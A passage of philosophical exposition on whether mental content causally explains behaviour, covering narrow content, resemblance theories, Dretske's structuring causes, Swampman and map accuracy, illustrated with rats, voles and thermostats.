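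De Muijnck (2002) objects that the demand for locality confuses the interaction of objects, which may well have to be local, with the dependence of one event or state of affairs on another. If causation is dependence, there is no reason to exclude a distant relation in advance. The intervention test supports this, since it does not require a cause to touch its effect. However, content passes the test only if changing it would change the movement, and changing it while holding the firing fixed would not.

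Lalor also disputes the premise, but argues that the powers of Theo's desire are not all in his head. The desire can get him to a bag of briquets only because there are phone books and dealers who know what briquets are. Lalor counts the phone books and dealers as part of the physical basis of the desire's powers, and holds that they act on Theo and on one another in ordinary ways. Colin McGinn takes the opposite view, that mental states affect the world only through the body's motor system, which does not need to be able to respond to the distant things that thoughts are about.

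Lalor seems right that nobody could predict from Theo's neurons alone what he will bring home. But the phone book affects Theo through his eyes, and the dealer's answer through his ears. They help explain how the desire leads to a purchase, but they don't show that any one of his movements would have been different if the same brain state had been a desire for something else.

### Content that duplicates share

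Another response is to look for a kind of content that physical duplicates must share. Philosophers call this *narrow* content, and they call content that depends on surroundings *broad*. If the two voles' gauges have the same narrow content, that content could be a property of the firing itself, present where the firing has its effects.

Jerry Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function from contexts to truth conditions, so that an animal's surroundings determine what would make its representation true. A reading of 20 means "fat is low" in a vole whose reading has a history of tracking fat and "water is low" in one whose reading has a history of tracking water, but both voles have the same function. Ned Block and Brian Loar suggested instead that narrow content is a state's *short-armed functional role*, meaning only its causal connections inside the head.

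Uriah Kriegel, whom O'Brien quotes, reports the standard complaint that neither of these is real content. Someone who thinks of an apple is thinking about a fruit, not about a function or a role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point by noting that a quarter and a perfect slug have the same effects on the vending machine. A philosopher might say both have "narrow value", but this would be value in name only. The problem is especially serious for a gauge, because a function from contexts to truth conditions has no truth condition of its own, so a reading with only narrow content is neither right nor wrong about anything. Narrow content may be a cause, but the causal role of representation was worth asking about because representations can be right or wrong.

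### A thermostat that resembles the weather

O'Brien wants content that is local enough to cause behaviour but still about the world. He starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's view that representation involves a vehicle, an object and an interpretation, which is the vehicle's effect on whoever uses it. On this view, a painting is about a woman only because it makes viewers think of one. If a vehicle in the brain also depended on a further thought, that thought would need another, and so on. O'Brien avoids this regress by taking the interpretation of a vehicle in the brain to be a change in behavioural dispositions. Roughly, a state is about food because it equips an animal to respond selectively to food. These dispositions belong to the brain, so they are present when the animal acts.

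This leaves open how a vehicle comes to give an animal the right dispositions. Many philosophers have held that a vehicle has its content because its object causes it, or used to. O'Brien argues that this is the wrong relation, using another of Dretske's examples, a thermostat with a strip made of two metals. The strip bends as the room cools, and at a certain curvature it closes a circuit that lights the furnace. Two relations hold between the strip and the room:

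- Changes in temperature cause changes in the strip.
- The strip's curvature varies in step with the temperature.

O'Brien concludes that a thermostat's strip can run the furnace because its curvature matches the temperature, not because it is causally connected to the temperature. A strip that warmed and cooled without bending would still have that connection but could not run the furnace, while a strip whose curvature happened to follow the temperature without any causal connection would run it properly.

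O'Brien calls this matching *second-order resemblance*. The relations among the strip's curvatures mirror the relations among temperatures, so a greater bend goes with a colder room, even though the strip is not cold and does not look like cold air. Such resemblance is easy to find, since the same curvatures also mirror any other set of quantities ordered in the same way. O'Brien uses dispositions to narrow the choice. The thermostat's control of a furnace determines that the curvatures represent temperature, and the resemblance then determines which temperature each one represents.

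Koch replies that the dispositions have already solved the problem. On Koch's reading, a disposition is the property of having some other property that would produce a certain behaviour in response to a certain stimulus. It can be intrinsic to the brain, and it connects the animal to its surroundings when the stimulus arrives. If that explains why content seems relational, the content causation problem does not support resemblance or any other theory of how content is fixed. Koch also wonders whether O'Brien has rejected the problem instead of solving it. The pattern among a set of vehicles depends on their intrinsic properties taken together, so content may not be relational, and the real puzzle may be how a representation comes to apply to a target.

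In *Rehabilitating Resemblance Redux*, O'Brien argues that explaining content by dispositions alone would preserve content but remove its causal role. If an animal's dispositions determine what its states mean, then meaning is a product of those dispositions and cannot help to produce them. Daniel Dennett accepts that result, but O'Brien does not. For O'Brien, how a vehicle creates dispositions needs explaining, just as it needs explaining how the *Mona Lisa* makes people think of a dark-haired woman. With the painting, part of the explanation is that viewers recognise a resemblance. O'Brien argues that resemblance must play a similar part in the brain, because causal relations can't provide the explanation and conventions would need a mind to interpret them.

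The comparison with the painting is of limited help because viewers can see the canvas and already know what women look like, while no part of a thermostat compares the strip with the room. If someone installs an identical thermostat where humidity bends the strip and temperature does not, the circuit still closes at the same curvature. The curvature, which is in the device, closes the circuit, rather than the match between the curvature and the temperature. O'Brien comes close to saying this when he writes that the structural properties of vehicles, which ground the resemblance, can shape dispositions. The match does explain why closing the circuit keeps the room comfortable, but showing that similarity causes this success requires a separate argument. O'Brien also grants that it is uncertain whether the solution extends from thermostats to more sophisticated minds.

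### Local stand-ins for content

Perhaps content that depends on the outside world can affect behavior through something in the brain that reliably accompanies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply on which each broad content has an intrinsic stand-in, such as a pattern of firing, that acts as the local cause. Lilian believes that there is water in front of her and reaches for it. If she had not believed this, she would not have reached. That counterfactual is true even though her brain alone does not fix what she believes, because in her environment the belief and the brain state occur together. When we imagine her without the belief, we imagine her seeing an empty table, not living on a planet with different chemistry.

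This is an advantage over the soprano's song, and it explains why people can predict behaviour from beliefs without knowing any neuroscience. However, it doesn't show that content causes anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a test on which a relevant property must do more than accompany the property that produces the effect. The barometer reading in the earlier example accompanied the storm just as reliably without causing it. When the two voles' contents don't vary with their firing, their behaviour varies with the firing.

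Proportionality supported treating the goal, rather than its realizer, as the cause, but it also seems to count against content. Like scarlet in the pigeon's case, "standing for fat" looks too specific, since a gauge that stood for water would have sent the vole out at the same moment. In abstracts reproduced on PhilArchive, Yablo, who proposed proportionality, asks why unneeded facts about the surroundings should be more acceptable than unneeded detail about neurons. He argues there that states defined by their surroundings can still be proportional to their effects, and offers three models of how.

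Colin Allen argues that a brain state's effects depend on its content more indirectly, in a way Lalor compares with money. A counterfeit $20 bill buys as much as a genuine one, but if most bills were counterfeit, shops would stop taking them. Similarly, a brain state that lacks its usual content may have its usual effect on one occasion, but only because most states of that type do have the content. Lalor thinks this concedes too much, since any single state could have its effect without its content. Allen's view also shifts the question from what a state does on a particular occasion to why states of that type have the effects they do. Dretske's theory of structuring causes gives content its role in answering the second question.

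### Behaviour that is itself relational

So far the effect has been a movement, such as an arm going forward or a vole leaving its burrow. Psychologists usually want to explain an action, such as Lilian *reaching for water*. Her twin makes the same movement but is reaching for a different substance. If the effect is broad too, then the content of Lilian's belief seems to be what explains it. The firing would explain only how her arm moved, as in the example of hailing a cab.

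Ordinary descriptions of behaviour are often like this. Lalor, discussing Dretske, mentions two women who run with the same movements, one fleeing a rhinoceros and the other trying to win an Olympic race. A list of their muscle contractions would not show the difference. Fodor, among others, objected that classifying behaviour by its surroundings conflicts sharply with scientific practice, especially in neuroscience. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a biologist who describes an animal as fleeing has already referred to a predator.

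A more damaging objection is that the link between the belief and the behaviour is partly a matter of definition. Lilian's movement counts as reaching for water *because* a belief about water caused it. Similarly, whether a customer buys or steals a drink from the vending machine depends on whether the coin is a real quarter or a slug. The coin's origin settles what the transaction counts as, but it does not make the machine do anything. A defender of broad behaviour needs a case in which content changes what happens, and not only how it is correct to describe it.

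### Starting from explanations that work

Burge, and Gabriel Segal and Elliott Sober, think the argument has the order of inquiry backwards, because we learn what causal relevance is from clear cases of causal explanation. Psychologists explain behaviour by citing beliefs and desires, and these explanations often succeed. If a metaphysical principle implies that such explanations can't be causal, the principle is less certain than the explanations. The same reasoning would apply to explanations in other sciences, which also cite properties that depend on a thing's surroundings.

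This reply sensibly puts the burden of proof on the principle about locality, since a principle that ruled out much of biology would be suspect, whatever its appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts about the reply. The first is that explanation depends on what people can understand, while causation presumably does not, so a good explanation might cite something that merely accompanies the cause. The second is that the reply gives a reason to think content is relevant but doesn't explain how it could be, which was the original puzzle. Someone may be quite sure that Lilian reached because she believed there was water, and still not know what her belief's being about water contributed.

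### Goals whose targets do not exist

Goals raise a difficulty that estimates do not, because a goal's target, such as the vole's reserves reaching 60, may never exist. Lockery and Stich, setting out Dretske's problem, describe Fred, who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink. What he wants is a future state that may not come about, but his muscles contract in response to impulses arriving now.

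The content of an unfulfilled goal therefore cannot consist in a causal link to its target, which is awkward for the most popular theories of content. *Naturalizing Semantics* (Slater, 1990) examines how Fodor and Dretske each try to ground content in lawful or otherwise reliable relations. Fat could reliably produce readings of the gauge, but it is hard to see what reliable relation the vole's circuit could have to a plentiful autumn that does not arrive.

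Koch notices the same gap in O'Brien's account, which Koch reads as a causal process that begins with the represented object. An anonymous reviewer suggested to Koch that, for future events, the causal chain could end with the represented event instead. That would fit a vole whose goal causes it to forage until its reserves reach 60. Koch points out that this does not help with things that never exist. Many goals fail, so the outcomes they represent never occur.

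The value might instead refer to a kind of state the animal has been in before, as when a vole's reserves were at 60 last summer, but animals, and certainly people, can aim at what they have never experienced. O'Brien's appeal to resemblance explains such goals better than causal theories do. If the circuit's possible settings have the same order as possible levels of fat, then the setting for 60 gets its content from its place in that order, just as a thermometer has a mark for a temperature it has never registered. The target need not exist, as long as it would have a definite place on the scale if it did. This explains how a goal can be about something absent, but not how being about it affects the animal's movements.

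Accounts of *anticipatory representation* try to connect content with behaviour through what happens afterwards. Miłkowski (2015), in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, proposes that a state represents the future if a system uses it to guide action and then checks it against what happens. This check gives the state *satisfaction conditions*, the circumstances in which it would be correct, and the state needs no contact with the future at the time of acting. An animal's expectation of food at the end of a path is about food there even if there is none, in which case the animal's own machinery registers the mismatch.

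Miłkowski requires the system itself to detect the error. A mousetrap that closes on a finger has gone wrong only from its owner's point of view, because no part of the trap registers that it has not caught a mouse. Simple feedback does not meet this requirement either. The Watt governor, which uses spinning weights to steady the speed of a steam engine, lets in less steam when the engine runs fast, but it only responds to a new input and never evaluates its earlier output. By this standard the vole's second circuit may not qualify, because a mismatch between x and 60 shows only that the vole is still hungry, not that an expectation was wrong.

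Rats offer a better case. Some neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire when a rat is in a particular spot. As a rat moves through a maze, cells for places ahead of it also fire, in sequences called *sweeps*. These cover less than a metre, usually a stretch the rat will reach within seconds, and do not occur when it runs on a wheel. Miłkowski adopts the hypothesis that another region, the ventral striatum, evaluates the predicted outcome and later signals any difference between the expected and actual reward. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster also found brief bursts of activity that trace a path from the rat's current position to a remembered goal. Miłkowski acknowledges that researchers know little about how such expectations become linked to particular actions.

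In this example, the rat can run towards food that doesn't exist. Its present state, formed on earlier trips through the maze, guides the run. The food can be absent because whether that state is correct depends on a later comparison. The account applies more directly to expectations than to goals, since a goal that fails is not a false prediction. But to reach a goal by planning, the rat also needs expectations about where the paths lead.

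Daniel Hutto objects to accounts of this kind on the grounds that only the properties of vehicles make a causal difference. Miłkowski accepts, for the sake of argument, that this is true of the mechanisms that compare expected and received reward. Both are patterns of activity in the brain, and the error signal responds to a discrepancy between those patterns. But he answers that a fuller explanation has to cover more than these mechanisms. A computer's hardware and software explain why certain pixels appeared on a screen, but not why they formed meaningful sentences, or why the writer went back to correct a typing error. To explain that, we have to include a writer who knew English and had something to say.

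The writer's knowledge is an earlier cause, and Hutto could reply that it also worked through vehicles at every step. The rat's error signal is similar. If the rat expects food on the left and finds none, the discrepancy can change its expectations and so change which way it turns tomorrow. But the rat would have made today's turn whether the expectation was true or false.

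## Content as the reason a system was wired as it is

Dretske accepts that neurons move an animal's body through their physical properties, and that a physical duplicate in different surroundings would move in the same way. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he uses content to explain how the animal came to have its neural connections. A rat turns left because certain cells fire and those cells connect to certain muscles. Dretske argues that these connections formed partly because of a relation between the cells and the outside world.

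### Triggers and structures

If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw and puts it on a lever, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. The rat behaves only when something inside it makes the paw move. Dretske therefore takes behaviour to be a process in which an inner state, C, causes a movement, M. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) relates this to the difference between two ordinary questions. "Why did your arm rise?" is about an event, and facts about nerves and muscles answer it. "Why did you raise your arm?" seems to be about why one thing caused another.

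Such a process has a *triggering cause*, which sets it off, and a *structuring cause*, which arranged the system so that this trigger has this effect. In Dretske's (2004) example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer's mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bent a strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. Someone who knows all this may still wonder why the thermostat controls the garage door rather than the furnace, and more detail about the circuit would not answer that question. Perhaps the friend wanted to let the dog out in hot weather, or did it as a joke.

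The distinction doesn't require a new kind of causation. Ludwig explains that a structuring cause contributes to an effect by producing a condition, such as the wiring, without which the trigger would not have had that effect. The friend's work on the wires was also an ordinary trigger of a different effect, the thermostat's connection to the door.

### From a thermostat to a rat

Dretske's account of content starts from *indication*. On the strict definition that Ludwig reports, C indicates that F is the case if, given certain fixed background conditions, P(F | C) = 1. Lockery and Stich require only a strong correlation. For example, a wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in dry country it may also indicate that the year was wet. On the strict definition, a state that occurs without F does not indicate F, so indication can't be mistaken.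 Representation must involve something more, because a system can represent F as being the case when it isn't.

For Dretske, a state represents a condition when it has the function of indicating that condition. An engineer uses a thermostat's metal strip to switch a furnace because the strip's bending indicates the temperature. This gives the strip the function of indicating the temperature, so if a fault bends it the way cold would, it misrepresents a warm room as cold.

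Here the relation between the strip and the room has its effect through the engineer's knowledge, and knowledge is something a theory of content is supposed to explain. So Dretske needs a case where the wiring doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge, and he finds one in learning by reward. Suppose a rat's box has a light and a lever, and pressing the lever brings food only while the light is on.

1. Before training, some state C in the rat's brain occurs when the light is on. C indicates the light but does not make the rat press the lever.
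2. The rat sometimes presses the lever by chance. It gets food if the light is on and nothing if it is off.
3. Food strengthens the connection between pressing and whatever states are active at the time. C is regularly active at those moments, so C gradually gains control of the paw.
4. C gained this control because it indicated the light, so it now has the function of indicating the light. If a reflection triggers C while the light is off, C misrepresents the light as on.

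On this account, the fact that C indicated the light helped cause the connection between C and pressing, but it does not cause tonight's press. The light triggers C, and C moves the paw through its electrical and chemical properties.

This gives the relation a role it lacked in the cases of physical twins. Those cases held an animal's wiring fixed and varied its surroundings, and its movements stayed the same. Suppose instead that experimenters change the relation before the wiring exists. They take two rats that are alike and, in one, cut the link between the light and C, so that C occurs at random. Both rats get food on the same terms. In the altered rat, C is no more likely to be active during rewarded presses than at other times, so it does not gain control of the paw. After training, the rats are wired differently because C had different relations to the light. Lockery and Stich make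 a similar point. If only one of two twin rats has come to respond to the light, even a complete account of their circuitry would not explain the difference, because that requires their histories and the environments in which they learned.

Desires have a parallel role in Dretske's theory. A pure desire for a result R is the tendency to form a connection between an indicator and a movement when the movement brings about R. Roughly, the rat wants food because food strengthens connections in it. So what the desire is for also helps explain the wiring. This avoids the difficulty about goals whose targets never come to exist, because past meals shaped the connection, whether or not tonight's meal arrives. But it does not cover goals an agent has never reached, because those outcomes have never strengthened a connection.

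### What a synapse can respond to

Neuroscientists have observed selective strengthening of this kind in *Aplysia*, a marine mollusc. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the animal withdraws its gill, largely because sensory neurons from the siphon connect directly to motor neurons. A shock to the tail produces a much stronger withdrawal. When experimenters paired activity in one sensory neuron with tail shock, the gill's response to that neuron increased, but its response to an unpaired neuron did not increase in the same way. They traced the change to the synapse, or junction, between the sensory and motor neurons.

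This differs from the rat's case because the shock came whatever the animal did and strengthened an existing connection. Lockery and Stich argue that neither difference matters to Dretske. In both animals, whether a state gains control depends on what it indicates.

However, a touch on the siphon does not affect the synapse directly. The synapse strengthens when the sensory neuron is active at about the time a signal arrives from the tail, and both events occur inside the animal. Firing the neuron with an electrode at the right moments should strengthen the synapse just as well, even if nothing touched the siphon. Perhaps only the timing of these internal events changes the synapse, and the fact that the neuron's activity indicates a touch has no more effect on learning than it seemed to have on movement.

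Lockery and Stich answer that the physical details of how a connection forms don't matter, as long as what the neuron indicates explains why it was selected. This seems right but incomplete. Outside the laboratory, the neuron is active at those moments because something is touching the siphon. The touch is an earlier link in the same causal chain as the events at the synapse, so the two are not rival causes. The electrode is another way to produce those synaptic events.

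Hofmann and Schulte (2014) raise a more precise objection in *The structuring causes of behavior*. They distinguish the fact that C *means* the light is on, which on Dretske's theory is a fact about C's function, from the fact that C carries *information* about the light. They argue that the second fact is a better candidate for the structuring cause than the first, but they reject it too, and conclude that the real structuring causes are facts about things occurring together (*co-instantiation*).

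The rat shows why this is plausible. Suppose that its training included fifty rewarded presses. Indication is a reliable connection that also covers occasions that never arose, but only the fifty actual occasions strengthened the rat's wiring. If C had coincided with the light by luck on all fifty, the rat would have ended up with the same wiring. Such luck is very unlikely, though, and a reliable connection explains why rats regularly learn this task. Hofmann and Schulte's argument may rule out meaning as a structuring cause, but the cause it leaves, the co-instantiation of C and the light, still involves something outside the rat.

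They also argue that Dretske has to distinguish meanings more finely than is intuitively plausible. Lockery and Stich describe a related problem about which content a state has. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from milkweed, and viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but do not store it. A bird that has eaten several monarchs learns to avoid anything that looks like one. The state that causes this avoidance correlates with foul-tasting monarchs, monarchs in general, and the larger class of monarchs and viceroys.

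Dretske answers that the bird's state represents whatever explains its recruitment, which seems to be the foul-tasting monarchs. But suppose a rat gets food for only some of the presses it makes when a light flashes. By the same reasoning, its state C represents only the flashes that went with food, although the rat can't tell these from the others and presses at all of them. If such states instead represent everything that triggers them, neither the rat nor the bird is ever mistaken. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's notion of representation is useful for explaining animal learning but too coarse for human belief. For example, Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry but did not believe this of his mother, although they were the same woman.

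### Content that arrives too late

Ludwig's main objection is that C acquires the function of indicating the light only once it has gained control of the paw. By then C already causes pressing, so the function cannot explain how C came to cause it.

Ludwig also puts the objection in terms of Dretske's definition. For C to represent the light is for C to have come to cause some movement because it indicated the light. Now take the explanation "C causes pressing because C represents the light" and replace the last part with its definition:

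C causes pressing because (C causes some movement because C indicated the light).

The part in brackets states that C causes a movement and gives the reason. But whatever explains why C causes pressing must also explain why it causes some movement, and C causes some movement only because it indicated the light. The fact that this is the reason is not a further cause. Dretske could avoid the problem by defining representation as past indication alone, but then almost everything would represent something, because almost anything that has existed for a while has indicated something.

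Lynne Rudder Baker also argued that Dretske's explanation is circular. *How Can Content Have Causal Role?*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with a brain state that acquires a "dormitive virtue" over sixteen waking hours. The virtue supposedly explains why the person then sleeps, but if it is only whatever the process of staying awake produced, mentioning it adds nothing to a description of that process. The notes suggest a weaker reading of Dretske, in which content has no literal causal role but still helps people understand behaviour.

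Dretske replied to Ludwig that the structuring cause is the earlier indication, not the content itself, and that mentioning the content directs attention to that indication. Ludwig wonders why people would not just mention the earlier indication, and adds that on this reply reasons still do not cause behaviour.

Ludwig seems right that a function cannot help to produce the process that creates it. Ludwig instead explains the wiring by C's earlier indication of the light, but that is also a relation between an inner state and something outside the rat. The objection therefore defeats the claim that *content* wired the rat, but a relation to the outside world may still have helped to do so.

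Human action raises a further difficulty, because beliefs rarely have one characteristic effect. In Ludwig's example, a person who believes that someone has insulted them may do nothing, return the insult or plot revenge, depending on what else they believe and want. If learning connected the belief to one of these responses, the belief's content cannot explain why it later leads to another. Dretske could say that learning gives a belief a role in combination with other states, rather than tying it to one movement. Ludwig doubts that simple reward could do this, because the role would have to depend on the distant things each belief is about, and rewards affect an animal only through the stimuli that reach it.

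The wiring also has a neural explanation. Certain cells were active together, a reward signal followed, and the connection between them grew stronger. If a complete neural account of the trigger threatens to exclude content, a complete neural account of the structuring cause poses the same threat at an earlier time. Ludwig thinks the solution is to explain how reasons depend on neural facts. A desk's solidity and the electrostatic forces at its surface both explain why a computer doesn't sink through it. These explanations don't compete, because the desk's microstructure accounts for its solidity.

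### The movement happening now

Many critics thought Dretske had answered the wrong question. He explained why one type of state causes one type of movement rather than another, but they wanted to know how content contributes each time a particular state causes a particular movement (Figdor 2003, *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*).

Figdor tries to meet this demand using Dretske's own theory. Dretske defends a non-reductive account of behaviour, on which pressing a lever is more than the movement of a paw. Figdor argues that the same metaphysics can apply to mental states, and that their content can then play the causal role the critics wanted. Anyone who defends this extension still has to explain what content adds to the trigger, given that duplicates with different contents move in the same way.

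In *Mental Causation* (1999), Dretske accepts both that meaning depends on things outside the agent and that causation depends on what is inside. Most people infer from this that meaning is epiphenomenal. Dretske replies that the inference also assumes that reasons cause the behaviour they explain, which he denies. Reasons can then still explain behaviour, but his account does not make the rat's representation of the light a cause of tonight's press.

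### A duplicate with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning it into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds it makes, because it never learned anything. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan distinguishes this concern from her own, which is that Swampman did not evolve. On her view, nothing in Swampman's body has a biological function, so thinking is not a function of its brain.

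A simpler test of Dretske's theory would be a swamp rat, an exact duplicate of the trained rat that forms by chance beside the lever. When the light goes on, C occurs and the paw comes down. No training connected C to the paw, so on Dretske's account C represents nothing, even though it does everything that C does in the trained rat.

The swamp rat case shows that, given a brain's present state, its history makes no further difference to what the animal does next. It does not rule out that history helped produce the trained rat's brain. The trained rat got its wiring through training, while the swamp rat got the same wiring by chance. Similarly, two garages could have the same odd wiring, one for the dog's sake and the other as a joke.

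Many philosophers still find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Ludwig similarly argues that we would cite reasons to explain what someone did even if that person had existed for only five minutes, or had lived for thirty years without the right kind of learning. Dretske tries to weaken such intuitions by imagining a whirlwind that assembles a duplicate of a Toyota Tercel from scrap. Nobody gave the duplicate's gas gauge the job of indicating the fuel level, so Dretske expects people to agree that the gauge does not represent it, and then to say the same about Swampman.

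*Teleosemantics and Swampman* also defends the view that Swampman's states have no true or false content, and explains why he would still get around so well. Davidson's brain contains a model whose structure matches his house, and Swampman's brain contains the same structure by luck. The match helps to explain how either of them finds the door. But only Davidson's success is also explained by the house having shaped the model, so Dretske's way of making content relevant doesn't work for Swampman.

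Some philosophers want to define content by how a creature would respond to its surroundings from now on, which would let Swampman have thoughts. Millikan objects that these dispositions don't pick out the right things. Swampman would respond to Davidson's wife, but also to a lookalike from Australia, and it would take a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland for a real one. Excluding such cases requires a standard of normal conditions, and Millikan argues that only history can provide one. If she is right, content depends on history, but it doesn't follow that the history affects what the creature does now.

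Several defenders of historical theories say they mean to explain only real animals. David Papineau compares Swampman to an imaginary liquid that plays the role of water but does not refute the claim that water is H₂O. In *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, Peters (2014) replies with a more realistic case. Some animal must have been the first to acquire, by mutation, an inner state that responded to something important and made the animal do something useful about it. The state had a history of selection only in the animal's offspring, so on a historical theory only the offspring had a representation, although parent and offspring behaved the same way.

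Peters suggests that one could make the same argument with a single animal before and after learning, since it would be physically identical at both times. That does not work against Dretske, because he holds that learning consists in a change to the animal's connections. A better parallel would be an animal that happened to have the useful connection before any reward had strengthened it.

### Selection over generations

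Evolution can also shape wiring according to its effects. On *selected-effects* theories, the function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive and reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that most theories connecting content with function rely on natural selection or a similar process. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, counts learning with feedback and the persistence of individual organisms among the processes that can establish functions.

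Learning seems to suit Dretske's purpose better than natural selection does. The trained rat's state C was active in the light when food arrived, and this changed the rat's own brain. Suppose instead that a vole inherits a connection that makes it freeze at the shape of an owl. Its own neurons had indicated nothing before the connection formed, and the relation to owls that mattered was one that held in its ancestors. Selection explains why such voles are common, because voles without the connection left fewer young. It is less clear that selection explains why this particular vole has the connection, which developed from genes it got from its parents.

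In *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, van Hateren (2017) argues that selected-effects theories leave functions without causal force in the present. A physical process moves from one momentary state to the next, and no state contains explicit information about how it came about. Reproduction is also such a process, so it cannot carry a history of selection forward as an additional cause. Van Hateren also thinks it is circular to call DNA a memory of past selection, because memory is itself a biological function. If functions are causes now, physically identical organisms must have identical functions. A theory violates this condition if it assigns different functions to Davidson and Swampman, his physical duplicate with no history of selection.

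The same objection applies to learning. The philosopher Justin Garson has extended selected-effects theory to processes that select among neurons or synapses within a lifetime. Van Hateren argues that this selection happens before the animal uses the resulting function, so the theory again depends on memory.

This would be a strong objection to the view that past selection acts directly on the present, but Dretske needs only an ordinary chain of causes. The light and the food changed a synapse, the change lasted, and the synapse now affects the paw. No later state has to contain a record of the earlier ones. But van Hateren wants the function itself to have an effect now, beyond the effects of the physical structure, and such a chain does not provide that. Whether the rat's state C represents the light correctly tonight does not depend on the past. If C occurs while the light is off, the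 rat presses the lever and gets no food.

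## Accuracy as a cause of success

Even if a representation's accuracy doesn't affect what an animal does, it may affect whether the action succeeds, as with the rat that presses its lever while the light is off. Philosophers have developed this idea most fully for internal maps.

### One map in two mazes

Suppose a rat has learned a maze in the dark. A corridor ends at a junction, with a short dead end on the right and a long passage to food on the left. The rat's map of the maze is a pattern of activity among its place cells, in which cells that tend to fire together represent places that are close together. Experimenters then put the rat in a mirror image of the maze and remove every smell and sound that could distinguish the two.

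If the rat relies on the same map in both mazes, it runs two metres and turns left in both, with the same neurons firing and the same muscles contracting. In the first maze it carries on down the passage and eats. In the second it soon meets a wall, and its movements differ only from then on. The fit between map and maze might explain why the rat eats in the first maze, but it can't explain the left turn, because the rat turns left whether or not the map fits.

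Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue in *Structural representations* that accuracy is a cause of success. They focus on structural similarity, O'Brien's second-order resemblance, in which relations within a vehicle mirror relations within its target. This similarity comes in degrees. On Woodward's intervention test, the degree of similarity between the rat's map and the maze is a cause of the rat's success if changing it would change how often the rat finds the food.

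They imagine an experiment in which someone puts a rat in a familiar maze and alters which of its place cells fire together, distorting its map of the maze by a known amount. If the rat relies on the map's similarity to the maze, it should find food less often as the distortion grows. They expect greater accuracy to help only up to a point, because a map that copied every detail of the maze would be slow to use, and a model that fits past experience too closely predicts new cases badly.

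### Whether the map alone could explain the meal

Nobody can change the similarity without changing the map or the maze. It might therefore seem simpler to say that the structure of the map causes the rat's success, and to leave the relation out. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this confuses action with success. Changing the map changes what the rat does, but whether the change helps depends on the maze. Two maps and two mazes are enough to show this:

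| | Passage on the left | Passage on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Map with passage on the left | food | no food |
| Map with passage on the right | no food | food |

Let q be the proportion of mazes that have the passage on the left. Then

P(food | do(left map)) = q, and P(food | do(right map)) = 1 − q.

Replacing the right map with the left one changes the rat's chance of food by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. If q is 0.9, meaning that nine mazes in ten have the passage on the left, the change is +0.8. If half do, it is zero, and if one in ten does, it is −0.8. But replacing a map that doesn't fit the maze with one that does raises the chance of food from 0 to 1, whatever q is. Woodward expects a causal relation to be systematic, so that particular values of the cause go with particular values of the effect, and to be stable when circumstances change. The relation between similarity and success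 meets both conditions, but the relation between the map's structure and success meets neither, because it varies with q.

The table also suggests a control, which is to reverse the map and the maze together. The rat then turns the other way and still eats. The changes to its movements and to the walls make no difference to its success, because the map still matches the maze.

This is a good argument against crediting the map alone, but it doesn't rule out crediting the map and the maze together. Choosing a map and a maze settles the fit between them, and the outcome depends on nothing else in the table. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also state the test so that an intervention must change X "and no other variable". Under a strict reading, nobody could intervene on similarity. They need something like the revised test that Woodward applied to total cholesterol.

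The fit between map and maze does well on the revised test because it groups together all the combinations that lead to food. Ten mazes and a map for each would make a hundred pairs, and one generalization about fit would cover them all. That is a reason to count the fit as a cause on the intervention test, but not to think that it acts on the rat in addition to the map and the walls.

### Accuracy without a map

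Gładziejewski and Miłkowski do not extend their claim to every device whose states vary with the world. In a thermostat, the metal strip's shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 34 °C than to its shape at 17 °C. The thermostat would still work with a strip whose shape at 33 °C was closer to its shape at 17 °C, provided that each shape occurred at the right temperature and switched the furnace correctly. They conclude that the structural similarity is epiphenomenal in a thermostat, although O'Brien had used a thermostat to show how resemblance could matter.

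However, the thermostat's success still depends on accuracy. If the strip takes its 33 °C shape when the room is at 17 °C, the furnace stays off and the room gets colder. The argument from the table therefore applies beyond maps to any state that can occur in the right or the wrong circumstances, including the readings of the gauge that tracks the vole's reserves.

Shea offers a more general account, on which correct representation explains successful behaviour and misrepresentation explains failure. Shea illustrates it with a simple machine that moves along a line and stops at a location T. One internal register, r, varies with the machine's distance from a fixed origin on the line. Another, t, holds a fixed value. The machine computes the difference

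δ = t − r,

and δ controls the speed of its wheels. If t is 8 and the machine is at 3, for example, δ is 5 and the machine rolls forward. At 8, δ is zero and it stops. It reaches the same place from many starting points, even if someone pushes it off course. Now suppose a fault makes r read 2 too high. The machine stops at 6, where r reads 8, and an explanation of the failure would cite the error in r.

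Stopping at 6 is a failure only if the machine was meant to reach 8, or something else makes 8 the right place to stop. As Egan reports the definition, an outcome is one of a system's tasks if the system produces it robustly and either a designer intended it or some process has stabilised it. That process may be natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival. Shea adds that success in this sense has nothing to do with being good, since someone who stabs a victim in the heart may have represented the heart's position correctly.

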